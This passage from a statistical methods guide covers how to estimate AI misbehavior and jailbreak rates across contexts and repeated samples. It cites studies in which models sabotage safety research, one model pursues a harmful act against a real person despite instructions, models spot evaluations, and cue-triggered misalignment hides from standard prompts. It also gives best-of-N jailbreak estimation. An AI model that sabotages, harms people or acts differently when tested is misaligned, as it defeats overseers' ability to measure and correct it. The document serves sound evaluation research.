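where the average is over the histories that the agent produces from x. Restarting from the beginning draws a new history each time and estimates p(x). Restarting from a midpoint keeps one history fixed and estimates p(x, h).

The failure rate from the beginning of a task and the rate from a saved midpoint can differ greatly. Suppose 5 percent of an agent's runs reach a dead end, after which the agent breaks a rule 80 percent of the time, and never otherwise. Runs started from the beginning fail 4 percent of the time, and two of them both fail 0.16 percent of the time. Runs started from a saved dead end fail 80 percent of the time, and two of them both fail 64 percent of the time. A company that saves an agent's progress and launches several copies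 from that point needs to know the failure rate from that point.

AISI researchers have tested models in both ways. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, Kirk, Souly and colleagues gave four of Anthropic's Claude models opportunities to sabotage research without prompting them to do so. In a separate test, they placed the models in runs where sabotage had already begun.

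In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-examined the most serious run from the AISI incident. They took a summary of the run from just before a harmful act against a real person and had the model continue from it in a simulated environment. They edited the summary to add evidence that the target was real and unrelated to the test. They tried nine different numbers of edits, from 0 to 16, and took 25 samples at each. Even with 16 edits, Mythos 5 went ahead with the act in every sample. When the summary also included an explicit instruction not to, it still went ahead in 3 of 25 samples.

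These results suggest that the failure rate from this midpoint was close to 100 percent, but they don't show how often a fresh run would reach that point. They are also averages over a group of similar contexts, because Järviniemi and colleagues chose the edits at random and averaged over the selections.

A broader test used 100 simulated scenarios, and most models ran three or five times on each. Mythos 5 attempted the final, most harmful step in 60 percent of its runs. Each run started with a summary of earlier failed attempts at the task, so this rate may not apply to an agent starting fresh.

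In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used a second model to play the user and the tools. This model can automatically rewind the conversation to a midpoint and try a different approach, so one scenario can have several branches. Souly and colleagues therefore count outcomes on the last branch, on any branch, and as an average over branches. If the tested model misbehaves only on the first of four branches, these counts are 0, 1 and 0.25.

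None of these counts estimates p(x). The branches share their opening steps, and the evaluator often rewinds because the model refused or suspected a test, so whether there is another branch depends on what the model did in the previous one. To estimate p(x), a tester would have to fix the evaluator's instructions and treat the whole procedure, including any rewinding, as one sample.

### Which contexts the rate averages over

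Both μ and ρ depend on how much weight each context gets. A test set usually gives every context the same weight, while in a deployment some contexts are much more common than others. If w(x) is the share of use that context x accounts for, then

μ = Σ w(x) p(x) and Var(p) = Σ w(x) [p(x) − μ]²

Suppose the earlier model, which misbehaves only when it has tools, does so at a rate of 20 percent in every context with tools. If half the test set has tools, μ is 0.1 and ρ is 0.11. If contexts with tools make up only 5 percent of real use, μ falls to 0.01 and ρ rises to 0.19, even though the model and its per-context rates are the same.

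Testers who draw contexts from a deployment's logs often remove duplicates first. This discards the number of times each text occurred, so a text that 500 users sent gets the same weight as a text that one user sent. It is better to keep one copy of each distinct text, draw as many samples from it as needed, and weight it by the number of times it occurred.

Testers can also treat a test set as a sample from a wider population of questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. If the test set is the whole population, more samples per question can make the estimate as precise as the tester likes. If the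 questions are a sample from a wider population, some uncertainty remains however many samples the tester takes per question, and the tester has to add questions to reduce it.

Results from one test population may be a poor guide to results from another. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimates how well differences in safety scores between five models would carry over to other benchmarks and agent software. The estimate was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly. Much of the variance came from models doing well on some benchmarks and badly on others. With only five models, the 95 percent interval ran from 0 to 0.88, so the study is weak evidence about how large the problem is.

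A realistic simulation doesn't solve this by itself. Souly and colleagues collected logs of AISI's own use of Claude Code, a coding agent, and ran the same tasks in their simulated environment. When they showed models a real and a simulated run and asked which was the test, even the best model was right only 62 percent of the time. But all the models they tested more easily spotted the test when it offered an opportunity for sabotage, because those tasks were unlike ordinary use. If a model behaves differently when a task looks like a test, its misbehavior rate on these tasks may not match its rate in deployment.

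### When the standard contexts look clean

Weighting can't correct for contexts that a test set leaves out. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows how much these omissions can matter. The paper is about *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave on unrelated questions too. Developers can try to prevent this by mixing in harmless training data or by using training prompts that present the bad behavior as acceptable. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether such methods remove the misbehavior or only confine it to certain contexts.

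They trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and asked each one eight open-ended questions, taking 100 answers per question at temperature 1. They then repeated the test with cues from the training data added to the prompts. One model had trained on recipes that were poisonous only if they contained fish, so its cue was a mention of fishing or the sea. For models trained on insecure code, the cue was an instruction to format the answer as a piece of Python code, or a statement that the answer was for a class. The results included:

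| Training data | Model | Misaligned answers, standard prompts | Misaligned answers, prompts with cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes, 20% of them poisonous | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three of the questions |
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

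The tester had to try different contexts to find the problem, because taking more samples from the standard prompts wouldn't have revealed it. With 100 answers to each question, the misbehavior rates on those prompts were already fairly precise, and they were low because the model behaved well in those contexts.

The formatting cue was in the system prompt, so every user of a deployment with that prompt would share it. Suppose half the companies that use a model have such a prompt and see a 25 percent failure rate, while the other half see no failures. If each system prompt counts as one context, ρ is 0.14, so the failures of two users at the same company are correlated even if they ask about different things.

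The percentages for mixed and teaching data are averages over several training runs, each of which produced a model with its own weights, and these averages can hide large differences between models. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on answers that matched a historical dictator's biography, with a system prompt meant to keep the models from adopting the persona. Under a slightly different system prompt, some of the resulting models never identified themselves as the dictator, while others did so in 90 percent of their answers. A company deploys copies of a single model, so it needs that model's rate rather than the average.

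Dubiński and colleagues call their setup small-scale and artificial, and it doesn't show how often real users' prompts contain such cues. The effect can also be small. When they trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations, only 0.41 percent of its answers to questions with the formatting cue were misaligned, and those answers were concentrated in two of the eight questions.

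## Choosing how many contexts and how many samples

A tester with a limited budget has to choose n, the number of contexts, and k, the number of samples from each, and the right choice depends on the goal. To estimate the mean rate μ, it is usually best to test as many contexts as possible with one sample each. Estimating ρ takes at least two samples per context, and about five are usually enough. Identifying the bad contexts can take dozens of samples from each context.

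### Estimating the mean rate

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. Written in terms of ρ, Zhang and colleagues' formula for the squared standard error of the estimated mean rate is

μ(1−μ)[1 + (k−1)ρ] / (nk)

For 1,000 samples, with μ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.4, the formula gives:

| Contexts | Samples per context | Standard error | Independent samples that would do as well |
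|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.0095 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.020 | 217 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.060 | 25 |

More samples from the same contexts soon add little precision. Ten contexts with ten samples each give a standard error of 0.064, and another 900 samples from those ten contexts only bring it down to 0.060. *Sample size determination for external pilot cluster randomised trials*, a tutorial for medical researchers, has an example with 14 clusters and a target error of 10 percentage points. At an intraclass correlation of 0.10, the researchers need 51 participants per cluster. At 0.15, 14 clusters are too few no matter how many participants each has, but with 20 clusters the researchers would need only 28 in each.

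*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) brought this analysis to language model evaluations, splitting the variance of a test score into variance between questions and variance within them. In one example, the per-question rates range evenly from 0 to 1, so ρ is 1/3. Taking two samples per question instead of one cuts the squared standard error by a third, and taking four cuts it by half. Taking more samples per question can never cut it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of questions uses the same total number of samples as taking a second sample from each, but it cuts the squared standard error by half.

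Miller also warns against treating all nk samples as independent. For 100 contexts with 10 samples each, that mistake gives a standard error of 0.0095 instead of the correct 0.020. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, recommend the mistaken formula for repeated runs of AI agents, although they don't seem to have used it for their own results. For 53 questions with 64 runs each, it would give a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points, but they report 8.7.

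The contexts have to be independent too. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. When Miller accounted for the shared passages, the standard error tripled. A tester who writes ten variations of each of 100 scenarios should group the results by scenario in the same way. The Python library *evalci* (2026) calculates such standard errors from a table of results.

With few contexts, even the correct standard error can produce misleading error bars. According to *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, the usual error bars, which assume the estimate follows a bell curve, are often far too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. Ten contexts count as only ten independent data points, however many samples the tester takes from each.

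If the tester cares only about a fixed list of contexts, the choice of contexts adds no error, and the squared standard error is μ(1−μ)(1−ρ)/(nk). Some testers estimate it by running the whole list several times and measuring how much the average varies. Wang shows that this method wastes information. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, an estimate from the results on each question was about 500 times less variable than one from the five averages.

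### When a new context costs more than a new sample

One sample per context is the best way to estimate μ only if contexts are cheap. If an expert has to write and check each one, it pays to sample each context more than once. For a given total cost, the standard error is smallest when

k = √[(context cost / sample cost) × (1−ρ)/ρ]

where the context cost is the cost of preparing one context, before any samples. If the formula gives less than 1, the tester should take one sample.

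Suppose a context costs $12 to prepare, a sample costs $0.50, and ρ is 0.4. The cost ratio is 24, so k is √(24 × 1.5), or 6. A budget of $3,000 then pays for 200 contexts with six samples each. At a 10 percent mean rate, the standard error is 0.015. Spending the same money on 240 contexts with one sample each would give a standard error of 0.019.

The tester has to guess ρ in advance, but a rough guess is enough. In this example, any k from 3 to 12 gives a standard error within 4 percent of the smallest possible. For agents, one run can cost more than preparing the context, which makes k = 1 the best choice again unless ρ is low.

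### Estimating ρ

Mondal, Vanbelle and colleagues (2024), in *Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient*, give a standard approximation for the variance of an estimated ρ:

2(1−ρ)²[1 + (k−1)ρ]² / [nk(k−1)]

At k = 1 the denominator is zero and the variance is infinite, so the tester needs at least two samples per context. Doubling the number of contexts always halves the variance. Adding samples per context reduces it a lot at first, but as k grows the variance levels off at 2ρ²(1−ρ)²/n.

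For a fixed total number of samples, this variance is smallest when k = 1 + 1/ρ. That is 11 samples per context at ρ = 0.1, between 3 and 4 at ρ = 0.4, and about 2 at ρ = 0.8. A tester who doesn't know ρ can take five samples per context, which keeps the standard error within 20 percent of the smallest possible for any ρ from 0.1 to 0.8.

The approximation assumes measurements that follow a bell curve, such as blood pressure. Yes/no outcomes are less informative when failures are uncommon. For the beta population with μ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.4, a large-sample calculation gives standard errors about 75 percent larger, but the best k is still 3 or 4. With 1,000 samples, they are:

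| Contexts | Samples per context | Standard error of ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | no estimate possible |
| 500 | 2 | 0.066 |
| 250 | 4 | 0.060 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.072 |
| 10 | 100 | roughly 0.19 |

The tester who ran 100 contexts ten times each could reduce the standard error from 0.072 to 0.060 by drawing 9,000 more samples from the same contexts, or to 0.023 by drawing them from 900 new contexts.

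The new contexts should come from the same population as the original ones. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) subtracted each task's average score before pooling results from several tasks. Otherwise, differences between the tasks would have raised the pooled intraclass correlation above its value for any single task.

Mustahsan and colleagues recommend many more samples, with 8 to 16 runs per question for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex reasoning. They base this on how their estimates of ρ changed as they added runs. On the hardest questions in GAIA, a test of AI assistants, the estimate for GPT-4o with web search fell from 0.43 with two runs to 0.30 with 64. Most of that fall probably comes from their method, which estimates the between-question variance from the questions' average scores. With only a few runs, those averages also vary by chance. Wang subtracts this chance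 variation. With that correction, a tester can use a small k and use the rest of the budget for more contexts.

These designs assume that failures are reasonably common. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* recommends using the intraclass correlation to plan studies of yes/no outcomes, except when the overall rate is very small.

### Comparing two models on the same contexts

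Repeated samples are worth more when a tester compares two models, such as one model before and after a safety fix. If both models get the same contexts, the tester can subtract one model's rate from the other's in each context and average the differences. The squared standard error of the average difference is

[Var(p_A − p_B) + (W_A + W_B)/k] / n

where p_A and p_B are the two models' per-context rates, and W_A and W_B are their within-context variances. If both models tend to fail in the same contexts, most of the between-context variance cancels. What remains comes mostly from sampling, and a larger k reduces it.

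In Miller's example with 198 questions, a tester who takes one sample per question from each model can reliably detect a difference as small as 13.2 percentage points. With ten samples per question, the tester can detect a difference as small as 7.5 points.

Miller's example used invented variances, but Wang later measured real ones for more than 100,000 pairs of models. Wang calls the within-context part *prediction noise* and the between-context part *data noise*. For differences between two models, prediction noise was usually larger than data noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, the standard error from the choice of problems was typically less than half the standard error from sampling. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, comparing models problem by problem and averaging over many samples cut the standard error of the difference from 6 percentage points to 1 or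 2.

Wang's finding doesn't show that a model's misbehavior varies more within contexts than between them. Wang measured only correctness and left open whether the findings hold for other kinds of test. The finding is also about differences between models. Suppose two models have identical rates in every context, and ρ is 0.9 for both. Var(p_A − p_B) is then zero, so the comparison contains only prediction noise, even though 90 percent of each model's own variance lies between contexts.

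### Finding the bad contexts

A developer who wants to fix a model needs to know which contexts cause trouble, and an average over many contexts doesn't help with that. A small number of samples can miss a bad context altogether. The chance of seeing no failures is:

| Per-context rate | 10 samples | 30 samples | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 10% | 35% | 4% | 0.003% |
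| 50% | 0.1% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

Measuring a rate takes more samples than detecting that it isn't zero. If a single context's rate is near 50 percent, the standard error of its estimate is 16 percentage points with 10 samples and 5 with 100.

Miller describes a shortcut for tests in which the model's first token decides the outcome, such as a choice between "approve" and "reject". A developer who can see the model's probabilities for those tokens can get p(x) from them without sampling. This doesn't work when the model acts over many steps or reasons before it answers.

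Drawing 100 samples from every context uses a lot of compute, and most of those samples would go to contexts where the model behaves well. To avoid this, the tester can use a two-stage design, drawing a few samples from every context and then more from the contexts where the model's behavior looks suspicious.

Suppose a tester takes three samples from each of 200 contexts in the beta population with μ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.4. About 38 contexts will show at least one failure, and the tester takes ten fresh samples from each of those, for a total of about 980 samples. A context that fails half the time has a seven in eight chance of showing a failure in the first stage. About 12 of the 200 contexts should fail more than half the time, and the first stage will miss fewer than one of them on average. It will miss 73 percent of contexts with a 10 percent failure rate, so a tester who cares about those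 needs more samples per context in the first stage.

### Keeping the second stage from biasing the estimate

The tester picked the 38 contexts because they had failed, and some failed by chance. Their failure rate averages 53 percent in the first stage but only 38 percent in the fresh samples. The tester should therefore use only the fresh samples to estimate a suspicious context's failure rate.

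The mean rate needs similar care. Pooling all 980 samples gives an average estimate of 21 percent, which is too high because the second stage adds samples only from contexts that tend to fail. Calculating each context's rate from all its samples and then averaging the rates gives 7.9 percent, which is too low. After the first stage, overestimates and underestimates due to chance balance out across contexts. The extra samples then correct the overestimates, but contexts with no failures in the first stage get no extra samples, so their estimates stay at zero.

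The simplest solution is to estimate μ and ρ from the first stage alone and use the second stage only for individual contexts. The tester can also take fresh samples from a random selection of the contexts that looked clean. In the example, those contexts have an average rate of 3.3 percent. Weighting each group by its share of contexts gives 0.19 × 0.38 + 0.81 × 0.033, or about 10 percent, which is the correct rate. These extra samples also show how much misbehavior the first stage missed.

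It is best to set the rule for resampling before the test begins. If the tester keeps sampling a context until the model fails, the share of failures in those samples will overstate the model's failure rate in that context.

### Keeping the samples independent

All of these calculations assume that samples from one context are independent draws at the rate the deployed model would have. In practice, the tester should:

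- start every sample in a fresh session, with no memory of earlier ones
- make sure that the software doesn't return stored responses
- use the deployment's temperature and other sampling settings, without reusing random numbers
- keep the same model version throughout, since a provider may update a model without changing its name
- reset files, accounts and databases between agent runs

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. In the example where per-question rates range evenly from 0 to 1, the model chooses between two answers. At temperature zero it always picks the more likely one, so every rate becomes 0 or 1 and ρ rises from 1/3 to 1. The mean rate can change too. A model that picks a harmful option over a safe one 10 percent of the time in every context would never pick the harmful one at temperature zero.

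Wrong settings can have a similar effect without the tester noticing. Wang suspected faulty settings when Llama models running on vLLM, a program for serving language models, gave more repetitive answers than expected. A tester who trusted such data would overestimate ρ.

*Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists hardware, the environment and the evaluation procedure as sources of variation besides sampling. If deployed copies will run on different machines or get different search results, those should also vary between samples in the test.

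The order of the runs matters too. If the tester takes all the samples from one context on Monday and all those from another on Tuesday, a model update on Monday night will look like a difference between contexts. It is safer to sample in rounds, taking one sample from every context in each round. The tester can then compare the rounds to see whether the model or its environment changed during the test.

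## Estimating the split from the counts

For each context, the test gives a count of c failures in k samples. The variance of the observed rates c/k overestimates Var(p), because observed rates differ between contexts by chance even when the true rates are all the same.

Suppose a model fails 10 percent of the time in every context, and the tester takes ten samples from each of 20 contexts. On average, about seven contexts will show no failures, eight will show one, four will show two, and one or two will show three or more. A histogram of the observed failure rates will run from 0 to 30 percent or higher and look like a mixture of safe and risky contexts.

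The law of total variance gives the size of the error. In a context with rate p, the observed rate c/k has mean p and variance p(1−p)/k. Over all contexts,

Variance of observed rates = Var(p) + E[p(1−p)]/k

Dividing this by μ(1−μ) gives ρ + (1−ρ)/k instead of ρ. A model with ρ = 0 would seem to have a ρ of 0.5 with two samples per context, 0.1 with ten, and 0.01 with 100. A larger k shrinks the error, but another method removes it with as few as two samples per context.

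### Counting pairs of failures

The method compares pairs of samples from the same context with pairs from different contexts. Take three data sets, each with 20 contexts, ten samples per context and 20 failures. The observed mean rate is 10 percent in all three, but the failures fall differently. The table shows how many contexts had each number of failures:

| Failures in ten samples | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
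|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data set A | 7 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Data set B | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Data set C | 14 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The calculation has four steps:

1. Find the share of same-context pairs in which both samples failed. A context with k samples has k(k−1)/2 pairs, and c failures make c(c−1)/2 pairs of failures, so its share is c(c−1)/[k(k−1)]. The average share over contexts estimates E[p²].
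2. Find the share of different-context pairs in which both samples failed. These pairs are independent, so the share estimates μ².
3. Subtract the second share from the first to estimate Var(p).
4. Divide by an estimate of μ(1−μ), which is the observed mean rate minus the share from step 2.

In data set C, the ten samples from each context make 45 pairs, or 900 over all 20 contexts. The contexts with 2, 3, 5 and 8 failures contribute 1, 3, 10 and 28 pairs of failures, which makes 42. All 200 samples together make 19,900 pairs, so 19,000 of them are from different contexts. The 20 failures make 190 pairs, and removing the 42 from the same context leaves 148. The results for the three data sets are:

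| Data set | Both fail, same context | Both fail, different contexts | Var(p) | μ(1−μ) | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 900 (0.0089) | 182 of 19,000 (0.0096) | −0.0007 | 0.0904 | −0.01 |
| B | 90 of 900 (0.1000) | 100 of 19,000 (0.0053) | 0.0947 | 0.0947 | 1 |
| C | 42 of 900 (0.0467) | 148 of 19,000 (0.0078) | 0.0389 | 0.0922 | 0.42 |

Data set A looks like it came from a model with the same failure rate in every context, and data set B looks like it came from a model that either always or never fails in each context. Data set C is close to the earlier beta example, in which ρ was 0.4.

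A shortcut in a spreadsheet is to take the variance of the contexts' observed rates (dividing by n−1) and subtract the average of r(1−r)/(k−1), where r is a context's observed rate. For data set C this gives 0.0442 − 0.0053 = 0.0389, as before. The two methods are algebraically the same when every context has the same number of samples.

If contexts have different numbers of samples, the tester uses each context's own k in step 1. In step 2, the tester multiplies the observed rates for each pair of contexts and averages the products. A context with only one sample has no pairs of samples, so the tester leaves it out of step 1 but still includes it in step 2.

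### Negative estimates and error bars

The estimate of Var(p) can be negative even though Var(p) itself can't. When ρ is 0, the two shares of pairs are equal on average, so the estimate falls below zero about as often as above it. With 20 contexts and 10 samples each, the standard error at ρ = 0 is about 0.03, so an estimate of −0.01 is not unusual.

A tester can replace a negative estimate of ρ with 0 when making a prediction, but should keep it when averaging ρ over several tests, because replacing negative values with zeros would raise the average.

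A strongly negative estimate suggests a mistake in the sampling. With ten samples per context, the lowest possible value is −0.11, which happens if every context has the same number of failures. A tester could get this result by using the same ten random seeds in every context, if one of those seeds leads to failure everywhere.

To get error bars, the tester can resample whole contexts:

1. Draw 20 contexts at random from the 20 tested. The same context can come up more than once.
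2. Keep all ten results of each context drawn, and calculate ρ. If a context came up twice, treat it as two contexts.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and take the range that holds the middle 95 percent of the estimates.

For data set C, the range is roughly 0.04 to 0.64. Most of this uncertainty comes from the two contexts with five and eight failures, since some resamples include neither and others include them several times. For data set A, the range is about −0.06 to 0.04.

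Data set B has only two bad contexts, too few for resampling to show the uncertainty in ρ. Every resample that includes a bad context gives ρ = 1, so the range has no width. (About 12 percent of resamples include neither bad context and give no estimate.) But the bad contexts could plausibly have a true failure rate of 90 percent, since there would then be a 12 percent chance that all 20 of their samples failed. With a mean rate of 10 percent, ρ would then be 0.89.

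The tester should not also redraw the samples within each context, because the differences between contexts already include the chance variation from sampling, and redrawing would count it twice. Redrawing can also bias the result. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how many of 100 harmful requests got at least one harmful answer in 100 attempts, and resampled both the requests and the attempts. Redrawing the attempts can remove a request's only harmful answer, but it can't add one to a request that had none. In a simulation, their 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 4 percent of the time, so they used only the lower ends, as cautious bounds.

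If the contexts are variations on a smaller number of scenarios, the tester should resample whole scenarios.

### Fitting a beta-binomial model

The pair method works for any distribution of per-context rates, but it gives only their mean and variance. To predict how often ten copies in one context all fail, the tester needs the whole distribution. Testers usually use the *beta-binomial model*, in which the rates follow a beta distribution and the samples within each context are independent.

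The probability of c failures in k samples is the ordinary binomial probability averaged over the beta distribution:

P(c) = (k choose c) × B(c+α, k−c+β) / B(α, β)

Here "k choose c" is the number of ways to pick which c samples fail, and B is the beta function, which most statistical software includes. The tester multiplies these probabilities over all contexts to get the likelihood of the data, then uses software to search for the α and β that maximize it. As before, μ is α/(α+β) and ρ is 1/(α+β+1).

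For data set C, the best fit is about α = 0.15 and β = 1.36, which gives a mean rate of 9.8 percent and a ρ of 0.40. The fitted model predicts that about 14 of 20 contexts will show no failures and two will show exactly one, which matches the data. A tester should make this comparison before relying on the model.

For the other two data sets, no values of α and β maximize the likelihood. For A, the likelihood keeps rising as α and β grow, which pushes ρ towards 0. For B, it keeps rising as they shrink, which pushes ρ towards 1. Software may report huge or tiny values for α and β, or warn that it did not converge.

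Fitting the beta distribution directly to the observed rates is a mistake. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* that this treats the rates as if they had no sampling error. Using the variance of the observed rates for Var(p) has the same flaw. The beta-binomial likelihood accounts for sampling error and gives more weight to contexts with more samples.

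### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Feng and colleagues used the beta-binomial model to study jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a language model to help with something harmful. A person can try the same request many times, so the researchers wanted to know what share of requests would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. Their method, SABER, estimates this share from far fewer attempts.

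They used 159 harmful requests and 12 combinations of two models, three kinds of jailbreak and two judges. For each combination, they made 10,000 attempts at every request, which gave them accurate figures to compare their predictions with. They then fitted α and β to 100 randomly chosen attempts per request and predicted the result for 1,000 attempts.

In the beta-binomial model, the share of requests that have never succeeded falls in proportion to N to the power −α, once the number of attempts N is large. So if U(N) is the share still unsuccessful after N attempts,

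U(1,000) ≈ U(100) × (100/1,000)^α

With α = 0.3, for example, each tenfold increase in attempts halves the share of requests that have never succeeded. SABER takes U(100) directly from the data and uses the fit only to estimate α.

The baseline treated each request's observed rate as its true rate, so it predicted that a request with no successes in 100 attempts would never succeed. Its predictions were off by an average of 12.04 percentage points, compared with 1.66 for SABER, Feng and colleagues' method. In the baseline's worst case, it predicted that 65 percent of requests would succeed within 1,000 attempts. SABER predicted 89 percent, and the actual figure was 88. SABER's largest error was about 6 points.

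The fitted values imply a ρ between 0.06 and 0.63, depending on the combination. For a given model and kind of jailbreak, switching between the two judges changed ρ by less than 0.04 but changed the mean rate by as much as 11 or 12 points.

These values of ρ are for a fixed harmful request rather than an exact text, because each attempt could redraw the prompt as well as the response. The values would probably be higher for exact texts.

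Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested a safety classifier that screens prompts before they reach the model, and their results suggest how large the difference can be. With one fixed prompt per request, the classifier let through all 100 attempts for 10 requests, none for 86, and some for the other four. That puts ρ for its decisions above 0.9. With 100 different prompts per request, it let through at least one attempt for 53 requests, but no more than 41 of the 100 for any request. The two sets of prompts also differed in style, so varying the wording between attempts may not explain the whole difference.

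Feng and colleagues also simulated different ways to divide 10,000 samples among requests. With true values of α = 0.4 and β = 4, about ten samples per request gave the most precise estimate of α, and about five gave the most precise estimate of β.

### Rates that one beta distribution cannot fit

The beta-binomial model passed Feng and colleagues' checks in nine of the 12 combinations. The other three were borderline or had more requests with rates near 0 or 1 than a beta distribution allows.

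Zhang, Liu and colleagues had less success when they tried a similar model on their own data. They had used one fixed prompt per request and taken 100 responses from each of three models, which were protected by a published defense. Many requests never produced a harmful answer, so they added a group with a rate of exactly zero and fitted a beta distribution to the rest. The table shows the percentage of requests with at least one harmful answer:

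| Model | Measured, 100 attempts | Fitted, 100 attempts | Predicted, 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.0 | 18.9 | 21.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 15.0 | 9.3 | 14.4 |

The fitted model underestimated the data it was fitted to. Its predictions for 1,000 attempts were lower than the results measured at 100, which can't be right because extra attempts can't undo a success. Zhang, Liu and colleagues therefore drew no conclusions about larger numbers of attempts.

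They attribute this to the shape of the distribution, in which some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt and a long tail of others succeeded only rarely. A beta distribution can have peaks at both ends, but its two parameters must describe both groups at once.

Their fitting method may have contributed to the failure. They used the method of moments, which matches averages such as those of p and p². Requests with high rates dominate the average of p², so the fit can be poor for requests with low rates, which determine how many requests succeed at least once. Feng and colleagues maximized the likelihood, which also uses the number of requests with no successes. Without a likelihood fit to the same data, we can't tell how much of the failure is due to the beta shape.

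Adding a group of contexts that never fail is still often useful. A plain beta distribution gives every context a rate above zero, so each would eventually fail if sampled enough. Feng and colleagues note that some requests may never succeed, for example because a filter always blocks them. They describe a mixture in which a share π of requests has a rate of exactly zero and the rest follow a beta distribution. The share that succeed at least once then levels off at 1−π with more samples.

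In a mixture, 1/(α+β+1) gives ρ only for the contexts that can fail. Suppose half the contexts never fail, and the rest follow a beta distribution with α = 0.415 and β = 1.66. The formula gives 0.325, but over all contexts ρ is 0.4 and the mean rate is 0.1, both the same as in the plain beta example.

With ten samples per context, the mixture and the plain beta distribution are hard to tell apart. The share of contexts with at least one failure would be 29 percent under the mixture and 31 percent under the plain beta. With 1,000 samples per context, the shares would be 47 percent and 65 percent. Predictions about contexts that rarely fail therefore depend heavily on which distribution is used, so rare behavior needs separate methods.

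If a tester suspects that the contexts that can fail form two groups, one with high failure rates and one with low rates, they can fit two beta distributions instead of one. That model has five parameters, or six if it includes a group that never fails, so it needs many contexts and more than a few samples from each. The pair method is safer for estimating only ρ, because a wrong assumption about the distribution's shape can't bias it.

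### Errors by the judge

All of these methods use the judge's labels, which are sometimes wrong. Random errors make ρ look smaller, while errors that affect every response in certain contexts can make it look much larger.

Suppose the judge makes random mistakes, marking a share f of good responses as misbehavior and missing a share g of real misbehavior, with the same f and g in every context. A context with true rate p then has a measured rate of f + (1−f−g)p. The mistakes therefore multiply the between-context variance by (1−f−g)², and the rest of the measured variance is within contexts.

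If a model always fails in one context out of ten and never fails in the others, ρ is 1. When f and g are both 5 percent, the measured failure rate is 95 percent in the bad contexts and 5 percent in the good ones, for a mean of 14 percent. The between-context variance is 0.81 × 0.09, or 0.073, and the total variance is 0.14 × 0.86, or 0.120, so the measured ρ is 0.61.

Consistent mistakes, by contrast, can raise the measured ρ. Suppose a model fails 10 percent of the time in every context, so that the true ρ is 0. The judge is right in 95 percent of contexts, but in the other 5 percent something in the request leads it to mark every response as misbehavior. The measured mean rate is 14.5 percent, close to the previous figure. But the measured rates are 100 percent in a few contexts and 10 percent in the rest, which gives a measured ρ of 0.31.

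Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found mistakes of the second kind. One of their judges counted a jailbreak as successful if the response contained no phrase from a list of refusals. They read the responses to one set of altered requests and found that 31 of 50 only restated the request. Such a response contains no refusal, so this judge can mark it as harmful every time.

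They also sampled 100 responses from Llama 2-7B to each of 50 unaltered harmful requests. The phrase-matching judge flagged at least one response as harmful for every request, and a language-model judge did so for half of them. With a single response per request, neither judge had flagged any. Nguyen and colleagues warn that picking out one response from many amplifies false alarms. For example, if a judge wrongly flags 1 percent of good responses at random, it will flag at least one of 100 good responses in 63 percent of contexts.

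Judges often disagree. Zhang, Liu and colleagues had two automated judges label the same 310,000 responses, and the judges agreed on 87.6 percent. Their median kappa was 0.41, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A tester should therefore use the same judge for every context. If a strict judge labels half the contexts and a lenient one labels the rest, the difference between the judges will look like a difference between contexts.

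People can check the judge by labeling some of the responses without seeing its labels. The sample should include responses that the judge passed as well as ones it marked, and at least two responses from each context checked. The tester can then do the following:

1. Estimate f and g by comparing the two sets of labels.
2. Run the pair method on the judge's mistakes, with "the judge was wrong" in place of "the model failed". A result near zero means that the mistakes don't cluster in particular contexts.
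3. If they don't cluster, correct the results. The true mean rate is (measured rate − f)/(1−f−g), and the true Var(p) is the measured one divided by (1−f−g)².

In the example of random mistakes, the corrected mean rate is (0.14 − 0.05)/0.9, or 0.1, and the corrected variance is 0.073/0.81, or 0.09, so ρ returns to 1.

The same correction makes the estimate of ρ worse if the judge's mistakes are consistent. In the second example, f is 5 percent overall and g is zero. The corrected mean rate is right, at 10 percent, but the corrected ρ is 0.47, even further from the true value of 0. The tester should instead have people read several responses from each context with a high measured rate and relabel the contexts that the judge got wrong.

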